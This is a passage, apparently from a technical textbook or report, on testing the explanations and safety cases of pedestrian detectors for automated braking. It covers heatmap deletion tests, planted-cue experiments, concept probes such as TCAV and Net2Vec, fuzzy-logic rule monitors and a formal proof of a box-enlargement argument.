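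Failing this test is a good reason to reject a method, but passing it proves little. A program that used the weights only to seed a random-number generator, then drew random speckles, would pass. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) also cites work by Yona and Greenfeld showing that the outcome depends on the data, so a team can't choose between methods on this test alone. Petsiuk and colleagues report that D-RISE's maps became unintelligible when they randomised the detector's weights, but they give no figures. A masking method is almost certain to pass, because a detector with random weights has no stable detection to explain.

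### Deleting the marked pixels

A more demanding test removes pixels in the map's order of importance, most important first, and records how the score falls. Suppose the score starts at 0.8 and falls to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 as the test removes 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the pixels. The average height of this curve is 0.35. A lower average means a faster drop, and so a better map. An insertion test instead adds pixels to an empty or blurred image, and a higher average is better.

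With YOLOv3 on the COCO benchmark, Petsiuk and colleagues measured deletion scores of 0.044 for D-RISE, 0.046 for plain gradients and 0.076 for Grad-CAM. The first two scores are practically equal, but the brightest point lay inside the object's box in 97 per cent of D-RISE maps and 73 per cent of plain gradient maps. This percentage is a good measure of a map's accuracy only if the network relies on the object itself. If a detector relied on traffic lights instead, an accurate map would score poorly.

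The score may also drop because deletion produces an image unlike anything the network saw in training. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish this effect from a bad network or a bad map. For example, in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025), some maps for a classifier did well on deletion although they marked the wrong places, apparently because removing pixels in a grid-like pattern disrupted the network anyway.

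One safeguard is to compare the heatmap with trivial maps. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) accepts a heatmap only if deleting the areas it marks changes the score more than deleting those marked by the best of three controls, with a confidence interval for the difference that excludes zero. The controls are random noise, a blob in the centre of the image and a map of the image's edges. For the braking car, the central blob would be a demanding control if the team cropped each image around the pedestrian, because it would cover the pedestrian.

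*Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (Florez-Zela, 2026) applied deletion to a fixed pedestrian detector, YOLOv8s, using 300 detected pedestrians from each of two sets of driving videos, PIE and JAAD. The study divided each group of 300 into thirds by the detector's confidence before making any maps. D-RISE's average deletion score rose from 0.083 in the least confident third to 0.200 in the most confident on PIE, and from 0.039 to 0.161 on JAAD. A naive reading of these scores is that the most confident detections have the worst explanations.

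The real reason is mostly arithmetic, since the deletion score scales with the detection's initial score. If a weaker detection starts at 0.4 and falls to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, its deletion score is 0.175, half that of the earlier example, although the detection score fell in the same proportions. In Florez-Zela's data, the rank correlation between the deletion score and the detection's initial score was 0.76. A team that compared raw deletion scores for daylight and dusk could easily mistake weaker detections at dusk for better explanations.

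Florez-Zela therefore compared only detections of similar initial strength, and the datasets still differed. In the three middle groups, the deletion score was 0.034 to 0.048 higher on PIE, and the differences were statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The same explanation method can thus be less faithful to the same detector on other streets, so a team has to test it on images from its own operating domain. The size of the effect is less certain because the study covers one detector and gives the largest deleted share of the image as 0.5 in one place and 0.3 in another.

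D-RISE also did much better than EigenCAM, a quick method that needs only one pass through the network (0.112 against 0.350). However, the audit doesn't include a central blob for comparison, even though each crop was centred on a pedestrian. It also leaves out the pedestrians the detector missed, who made up 27 per cent of those sampled on PIE and 21 per cent on JAAD. They matter most for a safety case, and the audit provides no evidence that heatmaps for them are faithful.

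The results of other recent comparisons also depend on the test. *EIVE* (2026) introduces an explanation method for transformer-based detectors and reports that it generally performs best, but D-RISE scored slightly better on deletion with Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compares several classifier architectures, each with an explanation method suited to it. Deletion scores ranged from 0.221 to 0.544, but only from 0.091 to 0.130 when RISE was used for all of them. A team that changes architecture should therefore repeat its tests of the heatmaps, particularly if its explanation method depends on the network's internal structure.

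### Planting a false cue

Nobody knows for certain what a normally trained detector relies on, so there is no correct heatmap to check an explanation against. To create a known answer, developers can train a detector to rely on something they have chosen. Petsiuk and colleagues placed a coloured dot at a corner of the box around every fire hydrant and stop sign in the training images, then trained YOLOv3 on them. On test images without dots, average precision was about 11 per cent lower than usual for hydrants and 13 per cent lower for stop signs, so the network had come to rely partly on the dots.

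They then moved the dot around. In one image, a dot on the background caused the detector to report a hydrant that wasn't there, and the D-RISE map highlighted the dot. An average of the maps for all hydrants had a bright spot at the corner where the dots had been. A developer who knew nothing about the dots might have noticed that spot. The experiment shows that D-RISE can expose a false cue, but Petsiuk and colleagues give examples rather than a success rate. A bright dot in a fixed place is also easier to notice than a zebra crossing.

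The braking car's team could measure the success rate by adding a small grey post beside most pedestrians in a copy of the training set, then training one detector on the altered images and another on the originals. The team would then need to check that the first detector misses pedestrians when the post is removed, because otherwise a map that leaves out the post might be correct. After that check, the team could make maps for 100 test images with posts. If the maps mark the post in 88 images for the first detector and in 6 for the second, the method usually finds this cue when a detector relies on it and seldom marks it when a detector doesn't.

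### From single decisions to the whole test set

Even a perfectly faithful heatmap explains only one decision. Safety engineers object that, before the car goes on sale, a safety case needs arguments about how the network behaves over a huge set of test images. Replacing the network with a simpler model that people can read would meet this objection, but would usually reduce performance too much.

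Averaging the maps helps a little. Petsiuk and colleagues' averages suggest that detectors find people mainly by their upper bodies. But if the detector relies on a traffic light in 3 per cent of cases, and the lights are in different places, the average map will hardly show it.

The engineers themselves break down performance by attributes of the images and the people in them. Some attributes describe the scene, such as the weather, the light, a pedestrian's size and how much of the pedestrian is hidden. Others are technical, such as blur or low contrast. The breakdown is laborious because there are too many images for anyone to look through and performance usually depends on several attributes together.

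Visual analytics software makes the work manageable. It lists each pedestrian in a table row with attributes such as height, position and brightness, alongside the detection result. An analyst can filter the table, plot one column against another, draw a frame around unusual points and open the corresponding images.

In one such analysis, the network marked the pixels that belonged to pedestrians. The analysts plotted each pedestrian's size in the image against the IoU between the network's marking and the correct one. Larger pedestrians generally had better results, as expected, but a few were large and still poorly detected. When the analysts opened those images, they found that some of the people counted as pedestrians were riding bicycles. They hypothesized that the network didn't detect cyclists well enough.

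This was only a hypothesis, because they had selected the images for their poor results and hadn't yet counted the cyclists the network detected well. The low IoU could also have come from the labels if annotators had, for instance, outlined the bicycle along with its rider. A fair test compares all the cyclists with walkers of similar size. Suppose the braking car's test set contains 600 walkers and 60 cyclists who are large in the image, and the detector misses 12 of the walkers and 15 of the cyclists. The overall miss rate for large figures is an unremarkable 4.1 per cent, but it is 2 per cent for walkers and 25 per cent for cyclists.

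The team also has to decide whether its safety requirement covers cyclists. If "pedestrian" means only people on foot, another component must detect cyclists, and the team has to name that component in the safety case.

A breakdown of test results can also lead to limits on use. Fraunhofer's *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic* suggests restricting a detector to people who are between 50 and 250 centimetres tall, 3 to 50 metres away and less than half hidden. These limits help specify what the detector can do, but a manufacturer can't enforce all of them. It can switch off the braking function above a certain speed, but it can't stop a child from stepping out from behind a parked van, so something else in the car has to deal with people who are more than half hidden.

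### Searching for weak subsets

A program can search the table by forming subsets from combinations of attributes, such as "children, half hidden, in rain, at dusk", calculating the miss rate for each, and listing those with much higher miss rates than the rest. This is quicker than looking at plots and may find combinations that no analyst would have tried. It can't find a weakness that none of the recorded attributes describes. For example, if nobody has recorded who is on a bicycle, the search may return "large, low contrast, near the kerb", and a person would have to notice that the subset contains cyclists.

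Testing many subsets also produces false alarms. The test set described earlier has 50 pedestrians for each of 180 combinations of age, occlusion, weather and light. Suppose the detector's true miss rate is 5 per cent in every combination. It would miss two or three people out of 50 on average, but chance alone would produce six or more misses in about 3.8 per cent of the combinations. The search would therefore report about seven weak subsets, each with a measured miss rate of at least 12 per cent, even though the true rate is the same in all 180.

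The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 180 subsets, the level of 0.05 becomes 0.00028, and the program reports a subset only if it contains at least ten misses. The Holm correction, which Florez-Zela used, is a little less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/180, the next smallest with 0.05/179 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

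Strict corrections hide real weaknesses, however. If the true miss rate in a subset is 15 per cent, three times the average, a threshold of six misses among 50 people has a 78 per cent chance of flagging it, but a threshold of ten has only a 21 per cent chance. The first search should use a lenient threshold, because an overlooked weakness could kill someone, while a false alarm only takes up some of the team's time. The team can then collect new images for each subset on the shortlist and apply the strict test to those. With ten subsets on the shortlist, the significance level for each would be 0.005, and 200 new pedestrians per subset would be enough to confirm most weaknesses of that size.

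The new test images are also necessary because a miss rate that was high by chance can appear to improve after retraining even if the retraining had no effect. Suppose the team finds a miss rate of 12 per cent in one subset, adds training images and measures 5 per cent on new test images. If the 12 per cent was due to chance, the old network would also have missed about 5 per cent of the people in the new test images, and the added training images made no difference. The team must run both networks on the new test images to find out whether the training images helped.

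### From a suspicion to a retest

Selvaraju and colleagues followed up their discovery about doctors and nurses by counting the men and women in the image search results they had used for training. The counts confirmed the imbalance they suspected from the heatmaps, with men making up 78 per cent of the doctors and women 93 per cent of the nurses. They then added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images per class the same, and accuracy rose from 82 to 90 per cent. This increase is less convincing than the counts, because they describe the test set for the second figure as more balanced, so the two figures may come from different images. They also report no comparison network trained on data changed in other ways.

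The braking car's team could investigate its cyclists more rigorously in five steps:

1. Suspicion: the breakdown shows a miss rate of 25 per cent for large cyclists. The team records how many subsets it examined before it found this one.
2. Explanation: the team makes D-RISE maps for missed cyclists, using the annotators' boxes as targets, and for walkers of similar size. The maps for walkers mark their legs, but those for cyclists mark only their heads. The developers suspect that the bicycle frame disguises the legs, and write down what they expect to happen if they remove it.
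3. Targeted test: on new images, the detector misses 44 of 200 cyclists and 5 of 200 walkers matched for size and light. When an editor removes the bicycles from the pictures, the detector misses only 18 of the 200 riders. Removing an equally large piece of background instead leaves the figure at 43.
4. Fix: the team trains five networks with additional images of cyclists and five with the same number of additional images of walkers.
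5. Retest: on a further set of 200 cyclists, the networks trained with more cyclists miss an average of 12, and the others miss 41. The team also repeats the full breakdown, in case the networks have become worse at finding someone else.

The safety case can then cite the miss rates from steps 3 and 5 and include the heatmaps as a record of how the team arrived at the test. If removing the bicycles in step 3 had made no difference, the team would have had to drop its explanation, but it would still have needed to address the 44 missed cyclists.

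## Testing which concepts and rules a network has learned

Safety engineers want to know whether a pedestrian detector represents concepts such as legs, and whether it treats them as signs of a person, because much of their knowledge about pedestrians consists of rules about concepts. A heatmap that marks a pedestrian's legs doesn't establish either. Schwalbe gives the example rule "eyes usually belong to an obstacle". By this rule, if a network registers an eye somewhere in an image, it should also report something there that the car must not hit.

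To check this rule, the team has to look for the concept "eye" in the activations between input and output. Pixels hold only brightness values, and the detector's output lists only people, because labelling eyes and wrists in every training image would be expensive. Annotators could mark the eyes in a test set, and testers could check whether a detected box covers each one, but that would only be another way of counting misses. It wouldn't show whether the network detected the eye and then failed to report the person.

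### Reading a concept from the activations

Each filter in a convolutional layer produces one feature map. Earlier researchers had looked for single filters that respond to a single concept. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, looked for weighted combinations of filters instead. To find legs in this way, the braking car's team would proceed as follows:

1. Choose a layer. Later layers usually represent objects and their parts better than early ones, but their feature maps are coarser.
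2. Collect images in which annotators have outlined the legs, run them through the finished detector and save the layer's activations.
3. Train a concept model, which has one weight for each feature map, to give high values over legs and low values elsewhere. The detector itself doesn't change.
4. Enlarge the concept model's output to the size of the image and compare it with the outlined legs, using images kept out of the concept model's training.

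In a later version by Schwalbe, the concept model computes

value in cell (*i*, *j*) = *σ*(*b* + Σₖ *w*ₖ *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)), where *σ*(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *A*ₖ is the *k*th feature map, *w*ₖ its weight and *b* a constant. Suppose three feature maps have weights of 1.5, −2 and 0.8, and *b* is −1.8. A cell with activations of 2, 0.5 and 1 gets a sum of 1 and a value of 0.73, so the concept model marks it as part of a leg. A cell with activations of 0.2, 1 and 0.5 gets a sum of −3.1 and a value of 0.04. The original Net2Vec has no constant, and it first sets the highest 0.5 per cent of each filter's activations to 1 and the rest to 0.

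The usual measure of success is the set IoU, which adds up the pixels over all test images before dividing:

set IoU = Σ (pixels in both regions) / Σ (pixels in either region)

If the predicted and true legs share 3,000 pixels and together cover 10,000, the set IoU is 0.3.

Fong and Vedaldi tested the method mainly on AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with 682 outlined concepts. Depending on the layer, the combination of filters did at least as well as the best single filter for 76 to 92 per cent of concepts. A filter could also respond to several concepts, as one did to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. The combination tended to fail when a concept had few training images or filled less than 1 per cent of the image on average, and the legs of a distant child fill far less than that.

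### Body parts and pedestrian size

The original method did poorly on body parts, with an average set IoU below 0.05, which a concept model could reach by marking the whole image as "leg". In *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, Schwalbe (2021) changed the loss and the training settings and dropped the step that reduces activations to 0 or 1. She then trained concept models for legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes on COCO images, using the classifier AlexNet, the larger classifier VGG16 and the object detector Mask R-CNN. Mask R-CNN gave significantly better results than the classifiers.

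Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, report the set IoU for two detectors, with the best threshold for each concept model:

| Body part | Mask R-CNN | EfficientDet D1 |
|---|---|---|
| Eye | 0.436 | 0.340 |
| Arm | 0.330 | 0.305 |
| Leg | 0.326 | 0.310 |
| Ankle | 0.210 | 0.142 |
| Wrist | 0.184 | 0.150 |

These values are low by the standards of object detection, but this measure gives low scores for small parts. If one cell of a feature map covers 32 by 32 pixels and a wrist covers 10 by 10, marking the right cell gives an IoU of only 0.10. The true regions are also approximate, because the researchers drew them as lines and dots at the joints that COCO's annotators had marked. An assessor can conclude that both detectors carry usable information about body parts. To credit this to training, the team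 would also need the result for an untrained network, which neither study reports.

A concept model's weights form a vector, so a team can compare concepts by the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Schwalbe found, as one would hope, that the vectors for hands and arms were similar, as were those for feet and legs, and that the vector for eyes differed most from those for the other body parts.

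She used the same comparison to test whether the networks represent a body part differently when the person is small in the image. She sorted people by their height relative to the image into "far" (20 to 38 per cent), "middle" (38 to 71 per cent) and "close" (71 to 133 per cent, which includes people who extend beyond the frame). In the best layers, concept models trained on a single size group had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the concept model trained on all sizes. Training on one size group sometimes gave worse results for that group than training on all sizes. Schwalbe concludes that the representation is mostly independent of size.

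A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so the directions are related but far from identical. The "far" group deviated most, so the evidence is weaker for distant pedestrians, where it matters most for the braking car. Even that group contains fairly large figures. At 30 metres, an adult is 57 pixels tall in the braking car's images. If the images are 1,000 pixels high, that is less than 6 per cent of their height, and the experiment excluded people that small. The team would have to repeat the experiment at the distances in its own contract.

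### Measuring sensitivity to a concept

Net2Vec locates a concept but doesn't measure its effect on the output. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, address this with Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). They train a linear classifier to separate a layer's activations for images with the concept from those for random images. The concept activation vector *v* is the direction at right angles to the boundary between the two groups. The sensitivity of an output to the concept is the rate at which the output changes when the activations move in that direction:

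sensitivity = (gradient of the output with respect to the activations) · *v*

With a gradient of (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and a vector of (0.6, 0, 0.8), the sensitivity is 0.30 + 0.08 = 0.38. The TCAV score is the share of images in a class with a positive sensitivity. If 170 of 200 pedestrian images have a positive sensitivity, the score is 0.85. The score does not depend on how large each positive sensitivity is, so 0.001 counts as much as 0.38.

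Even a set of random images produces a vector, and therefore a score. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random images, and accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution: Quantitative Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV)" reports a test on four networks trained to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in pictures with a caption written into the image. The share of correct captions differed for each network. Removing the captions showed how much each network depended on them, and the TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers matched this closely. Fifty people who looked at heatmaps correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50 per cent. The test is small, and a caption is unusually easy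 to separate from the rest of a picture, but few explanation methods have been compared with a known answer.

### Readable substitute models

Concept models can also supply the vocabulary for a simpler model that imitates the whole network. In *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021) built such models with inductive logic programming, a machine learning method that searches for logical rules that cover the positive examples and exclude the negative ones.

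They generated pictures of faces with the eyes, nose and mouth either in their normal places or mixed up, and trained AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNeXt-50 to tell the two kinds apart. Concept models located the facial features, and a program turned the locations into statements such as "part A is a nose" and "A is above B". From 100 images, chosen to include those on which the network was least certain, the learning program derived a rule. For VGG16, it was:

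An image is a face if it contains a nose and a mouth, the nose is above the mouth, and some third part is above the nose.

The third part must be an eye, since nothing else remains. The rule gave the same answer as VGG16 on 99.60 per cent of 1,998 images. The figures for AlexNet and ResNeXt-50 were 99.05 and 99.75 per cent.

This agreement is less informative than it looks. The networks were right on more than 99 per cent of the test images, so any rule that correctly separates normal from mixed-up faces would agree with them almost as often, whatever the networks were doing inside. The images that a network gets wrong are more informative, because a faithful substitute should make the same mistakes. VGG16 and its rule disagreed on eight images, and Rabold and colleagues don't report whether the rule reproduced any of VGG16's errors. The 100 images used to learn the rule also came from the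 network's test set, which they apparently used again to measure the agreement.

An assessor can test a readable rule's predictions on new images. The VGG16 rule places no condition on the second eye, so it would accept a face with one eye on the chin. If VGG16 rejects such faces, the rule does not describe its behaviour well. Rabold and colleagues add that the network may not rely on the chosen concepts. A network could, for example, use the shadow under the nose, and a rule about noses would match its output until the lighting changed.

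The concept vectors also vary from one training run to the next. Rabold and colleagues averaged the vectors from 15 runs to reduce this variation. A team that relies on a single run should at least check that another run produces the same result.

### A rule with truth values

Schwalbe and colleagues checked rules directly on a detector instead of replacing it. One of their rules is that heads and limbs belong to a person. Concept models provide the body parts, and the detector's boxes provide the people. The values lie between 0 and 1, so they use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. In one version, called product logic:

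*a* or *b* = *a* + *b* − *ab*

if *a* then *b* = 1 − *a* + *ab*

The alarm value is 1 minus the rule's truth value. For the rule "if this pixel shows a body part, it belongs to a person", the alarm value is *a*(1 − *b*), which is high when the network detects a body part but no person. The table applies this rule to single pixels in the braking car's images, using invented values.

| Pixel | Leg | Ankle | Leg or ankle | Person | Truth of the rule | Alarm |
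|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shin of a man whom the detector found | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Shin of the woman in the dark coat, missed | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Shin of a faint figure, missed | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Empty road | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Ordinary logic with a threshold of 0.5 would find no body part on the faint figure and raise no alarm, whereas fuzzy logic combines the two weak signs. This works only if the values are calibrated, so that, for example, about 80 per cent of the pixels with a value of 0.8 for "leg" show a leg. Schwalbe and colleagues found that the loss Schwalbe used in 2021 to improve the overlap led to poorly calibrated values, and they returned to a more common loss.

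The monitor averages the alarm over windows of 33 by 33 pixels and uses the highest average to judge the whole image. An image counts as faulty if at least half of the pixels in some window belong to a person the detector missed. For EfficientDet D1, one setting of the monitor flagged at least 98 per cent of the faulty images, and at least 60 per cent of the flagged images were faulty. Schwalbe and colleagues conclude that a single rule can uncover a substantial proportion of detection errors.

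That conclusion is too favourable for use in a moving car. The published scores imply that about 58 per cent of the images were faulty for this detector, so raising an alarm on every image would have caught all the faulty ones with 58 per cent precision. For Mask R-CNN, the share of faulty images was apparently 27.7 per cent. A constant alarm would then score 0.43 on F1, which combines precision and recall, while the monitor's best score was 0.47. Fuzzy logic clearly outperformed ordinary logic at the default alarm threshold (F1 scores of 0.59 and 0.42 with EfficientDet D1), but the advantage almost disappeared when the researchers chose the best threshold for each.

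The method is more convincing as a way of finding images for people to inspect. At a strict setting for EfficientDet D1, at least 95 per cent of the flagged images were faulty, although the monitor found only about a tenth of all faulty images. The researchers looked at the images that broke the rule most clearly and found that EfficientDet D1 missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden, and that Mask R-CNN drew boxes that were too small around people who appeared cut in two by an object. A team can write targeted tests for both problems.

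They also scored how well each detector's output satisfied the rule overall. Mask R-CNN scored at least 0.991 and EfficientDet D1 between 0.975 and 0.988, depending on the logic used. A safety case shouldn't present such scores as success rates, because every pixel of empty road satisfies the rule and raises the average.

Another rule, that a person should have a body part, is used to find false detections. It separated false boxes from correct ones well, but only 0.03 per cent of EfficientDet D1's detections were false, so most alarms were wrong at any setting that caught a useful share of the false boxes. Such rules can also be unfair. If a team required visible legs, the monitor might flag correct detections of wheelchair users.

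A monitor that reads the detector's own activations isn't an independent check. If a woman's dark coat and trousers hardly affect the activations, the concept model finds no leg and the detector finds no person, so the rule linking legs to people is satisfied even though both missed her.

### Present, correlated or used

According to *FastCAV* (2025), a network has learned a concept by a given layer if a classifier can separate the layer's activations for images of the concept from those for random images. Many studies rely on this inference, but *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) shows that a classifier can easily separate the activations without relying on the concept.

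They used ResNet50, an image classifier, and 148 concepts. For "horse", they trained an ordinary concept model on 50 images with horses and 50 without. They then collected images without horses that this model had wrongly classified as containing them, perhaps because they showed fields and fences, and trained a second concept model to recognise those images, so it never received a horse as a positive example. On new images, these deliberately wrong concept models still identified the original concept with an average accuracy of 74 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for the ordinary models and 50 per cent for guessing.

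The vectors of the two kinds of concept model had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary concept model's accuracy comes from features that merely accompany the concept. Separating the training images proves nothing here, because the layer has far more activations than there were images, and all 148 concepts were perfectly separable.

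In the braking car example, a model meant to detect legs might respond to pavements. Part of the remedy is to use concept models that have to locate the concept, as in Net2Vec. These generally matched the concept better than models that only judge whether it is somewhere in the image. The team should also test on difficult cases, such as pavements without people and legs against unusual backgrounds.

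TCAV has the same weakness, because its vector comes from a classifier of this kind. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to the concept "CEO", pinstripes came first, probably because of the suits in the example images. Likewise, a network with a high sensitivity score for "leg" could be responding to whatever usually surrounds legs.

Even a perfect concept model does not show whether the detector uses the concepts the model finds. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) gives the example of a driving network in which the concept "passenger pickup" becomes active but does not affect what the vehicle does.

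### Changing the activations

The team can test use more directly by removing the concept from the activations and letting the rest of the network run. If *a* is the vector of activations in a cell and *v* is the concept vector, scaled to length 1, the edited activations are

*a*′ = *a* − (*a* · *v*) *v*

With *a* = (3, 1) and *v* = (0.6, 0.8), the product *a* · *v* is 2.6 and the edited vector is (1.44, −1.08). Suppose that removing the "leg" component lowers the average confidence for 200 walkers from 0.90 to 0.55, while removing equally large components in random directions lowers it only to 0.88. In that case, the detector depends on something in the "leg" direction.

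TCAV measures the effect of a tiny step in this direction and removal measures the effect of a large one, so the two can disagree if the detector's response levels off. A large step can also produce activations that the later layers never received in training. Many layers can't produce negative activations, for example, so the confidence might fall simply because −1.08 is outside the range the later layers were trained on. The comparison with random directions reduces this doubt but doesn't eliminate it. If confidence doesn't fall, the detector may still use legs when heads are hidden, so the team should repeat the test on people who are visible only from the waist down.

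Changing the image and the activations together gives stronger evidence. Suppose an editor hides a walker's legs and the network's confidence drops from 0.90 to 0.50. The team then reruns the edited image with the original "leg" component restored in the activations, and the confidence rises to 0.80. Three quarters of the drop therefore depended on that component. This is a simple form of mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through a given intermediate step. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* makes mediation analysis part of a network's training.

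### Networks with built-in concepts

Developers can avoid some of this analysis by building the concepts into the network. In a concept bottleneck network, the stricter form of concept enforcement described earlier, the final layers receive only concept scores, so an assessor can change a score and recompute the decision exactly. Suppose the network's confidence that a person is present is *σ*(2 × head + 1.5 × legs − 2). With scores of 0.9 for the head and 0.8 for the legs, the confidence is 0.73. Setting the legs score to 0 lowers it to 0.45. The scores can still carry hidden information about the surroundings, as in the earlier example with traffic lights.

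A prototype network compares parts of an image with stored examples and bases its decision on the similarities. It might report a person because one region resembles a stored picture of a head and another resembles a stored picture of a leg. An assessor can look through the stored pictures but must also check which features the similarity depends on, because a region may match a stored picture in brightness rather than shape.

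The loss in accuracy depends on how much useful information the concepts or prototypes leave out, so the loss on one task is a poor guide to the loss on another. Kim and colleagues note that using only interpretable models may be costly for people who already have a network that works well. Schwalbe describes a method, proposed by Yeh and colleagues, that estimates the loss beforehand by inserting a bottleneck into a trained network and measuring how far its performance drops.

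Suppose the ordinary detector finds 970 of 1,000 critical pedestrians. A bottleneck network with eight body-part concepts finds 940, and adding concepts for bags, wheelchairs and bicycles raises that to 960. The readable structure would then cause 10 more misses per 1,000 people, and this increase alone is 100 times the total miss rate that the braking car's requirement allows. The team would have to eliminate the extra misses or use the bottleneck network only for analysis. It should also check who those 10 people are, because a fixed list of concepts is likely to work worst for people its designers didn't have in mind.

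### Searching and labelling features automatically

A concept model can find only what somebody thought to look for. If no one suspects that the detector relies on bus stops, no one trains a concept model for them. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, start from the network's own components instead. For each neuron, their program:

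1. collects the images that activate the neuron most strongly, 30 of them in some experiments, and crops them to the relevant region;
2. passes the crops to CLIP, a separate network trained to match pictures with text, which turns each into a vector;
3. averages these vectors and compares the result with CLIP's vectors for descriptions such as "leg" or "traffic light".

The team can then search the neurons by typing a word. It can also give the program lists of valid and spurious concepts, which the program uses to sort the neurons into valid, spurious and unexpected. The "unexpected" group is the main advance over concept models, since it contains features that were on neither list. Relevance scores indicate how much each neuron contributed to a particular output.

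However, the labels come from the images that activate each neuron most, and Fong and Vedaldi had already warned that such images can give a misleading picture of a filter's usual behaviour. A neuron whose top 30 images all show legs might also respond weakly to lamp posts, and the audit would still list it as valid. The labels also depend on CLIP, another network whose workings the assessor can't interpret and which may be poor at recognising blurred figures at dusk.

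Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are a problem for any such labelling. Sparse autoencoders try to separate the mixture. As *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains, an encoder translates the activations into a much longer list of features, and a decoder rebuilds the original activations from them. Training reduces

loss = reconstruction error + *λ* × penalty for active features

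so that only a few features are active for any one image. A layer with 1,000 activations might yield 8,000 features, of which 20 are active for a given pedestrian. Ideally, one of these stands for legs and another for traffic lights, and Dreyer and colleagues' method can label them in the same way as neurons.

*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports evidence of meaningful features in an image encoder, an image generator and a model that combines images with language. It also reports using the features to steer the image generator. This kind of intervention is better evidence than a plausible label. None of these models is a pedestrian detector, and the team would need to check what the autoencoder loses. If the braking car's detector finds 970 of 1,000 people with its original activations but only 930 with the rebuilt ones, the features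 omit something that matters for detecting at least 40 of them.

An assessor could reasonably use automatic labels to decide what to test. People could first check a random sample of 300 of the 8,000 features without seeing the program's labels. If 15 of the sampled labels are wrong, about 400 of the full set probably are. Suppose the team then switches off the 40 features labelled "traffic light" and the detector misses 30 of 1,000 pedestrians it had found, while switching off 40 other equally active features makes it miss 4. If editing the traffic lights out of the images causes similar losses, the assessor has good grounds to reject the claim that the detector responds only to people. If switching off the features has no effect, the assessor can't accept the claim on that basis, because the detector may also represent traffic lights in features with other labels or in the part of the activations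 that the autoencoder failed to rebuild.

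## Combining the evidence and finding gaps in the argument

A safety case can fail even if all its evidence is good. The braking car's team might have a large enough test, a measured reduction in misses at dusk and edited images in which the traffic lights made no difference, but the top claim might still not follow from this evidence. To find such gaps, Cheng and colleagues rewrote a small part of a safety case as formal logic and used a computer to check whether the conclusion followed. They started from their own definition of a safe detection, in which the predicted box contains the annotator's box.

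### Enlarging the boxes

Detectors often draw boxes that are slightly too small or too far to one side, so they fail that definition. Cheng and colleagues add a step after the network that enlarges every box. The developers work out the amount in advance:

1. They run the finished detector on the training images and pick out the boxes that don't fully cover the annotator's box.
2. For each of these, they measure how much wider and taller it would have to be.
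3. They keep the largest width ratio and the largest height ratio.
4. In the car, a program enlarges every predicted box by these two ratios.

The 40-pixel box in the earlier example lies against one side of a 50-pixel label. Its centre is 20 pixels from that side and 30 from the other, so it has to grow to 60 pixels to cover the label, a ratio of 1.5. In Cheng and colleagues' example, three boxes need width ratios of 1.9, 1.8 and 1.0 and height ratios of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.0. The program uses the largest of each, 1.9 for width and 1.2 for height.

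### From a diagram to a proof

Drawn in GSN, the argument has one claim and two supporting statements, and it looks complete. Cheng and colleagues then translated all three into logic:

- G1, the claim: for every image *d* in the operating domain, Cover(Enlarge(DNN(*d*)), truth(*d*)).
- E1, the training data faithfully represent the operating domain: for every relation *R* and all functions *F*₁ and *F*₂, if *R*(*F*₁(DNN(*d*)), *F*₂(*d*)) holds for every training image, it also holds for every image in the operating domain.
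- E2, enlargement works on the training data: for every training image *d*, Cover(Enlarge(DNN(*d*)), label(*d*)).

DNN(*d*) stands for the network's box, label(*d*) for the annotator's box and truth(*d*) for the box the pedestrian actually occupies. Cover(*A*, *B*) means *A* covers *B*.

E2 is about labels, whereas G1 is about real pedestrians. From E1 and E2 alone, the most that anyone can prove is that the enlarged boxes would cover whatever the annotators would have drawn. If an annotator cut off a man's outstretched arm, a box could satisfy E2 and still leave the arm uncovered. Cheng and colleagues had to add two statements:

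- E3: for every training image *d*, Cover(label(*d*), truth(*d*)).
- E4: if *A* covers *B* and *B* covers *C*, then *A* covers *C*.

E4 is the transitivity rule, which people apply without noticing but which must be stated for a computer. The proof has two steps. First, in any training image, the enlarged box covers the label (E2) and the label covers the pedestrian (E3), so the enlarged box covers the pedestrian (E4). Second, E1 extends this result to the operating domain, with Cover as the relation, Enlarge as *F*₁ and truth as *F*₂. Cheng and colleagues checked both steps with PVS, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from the ones before it.

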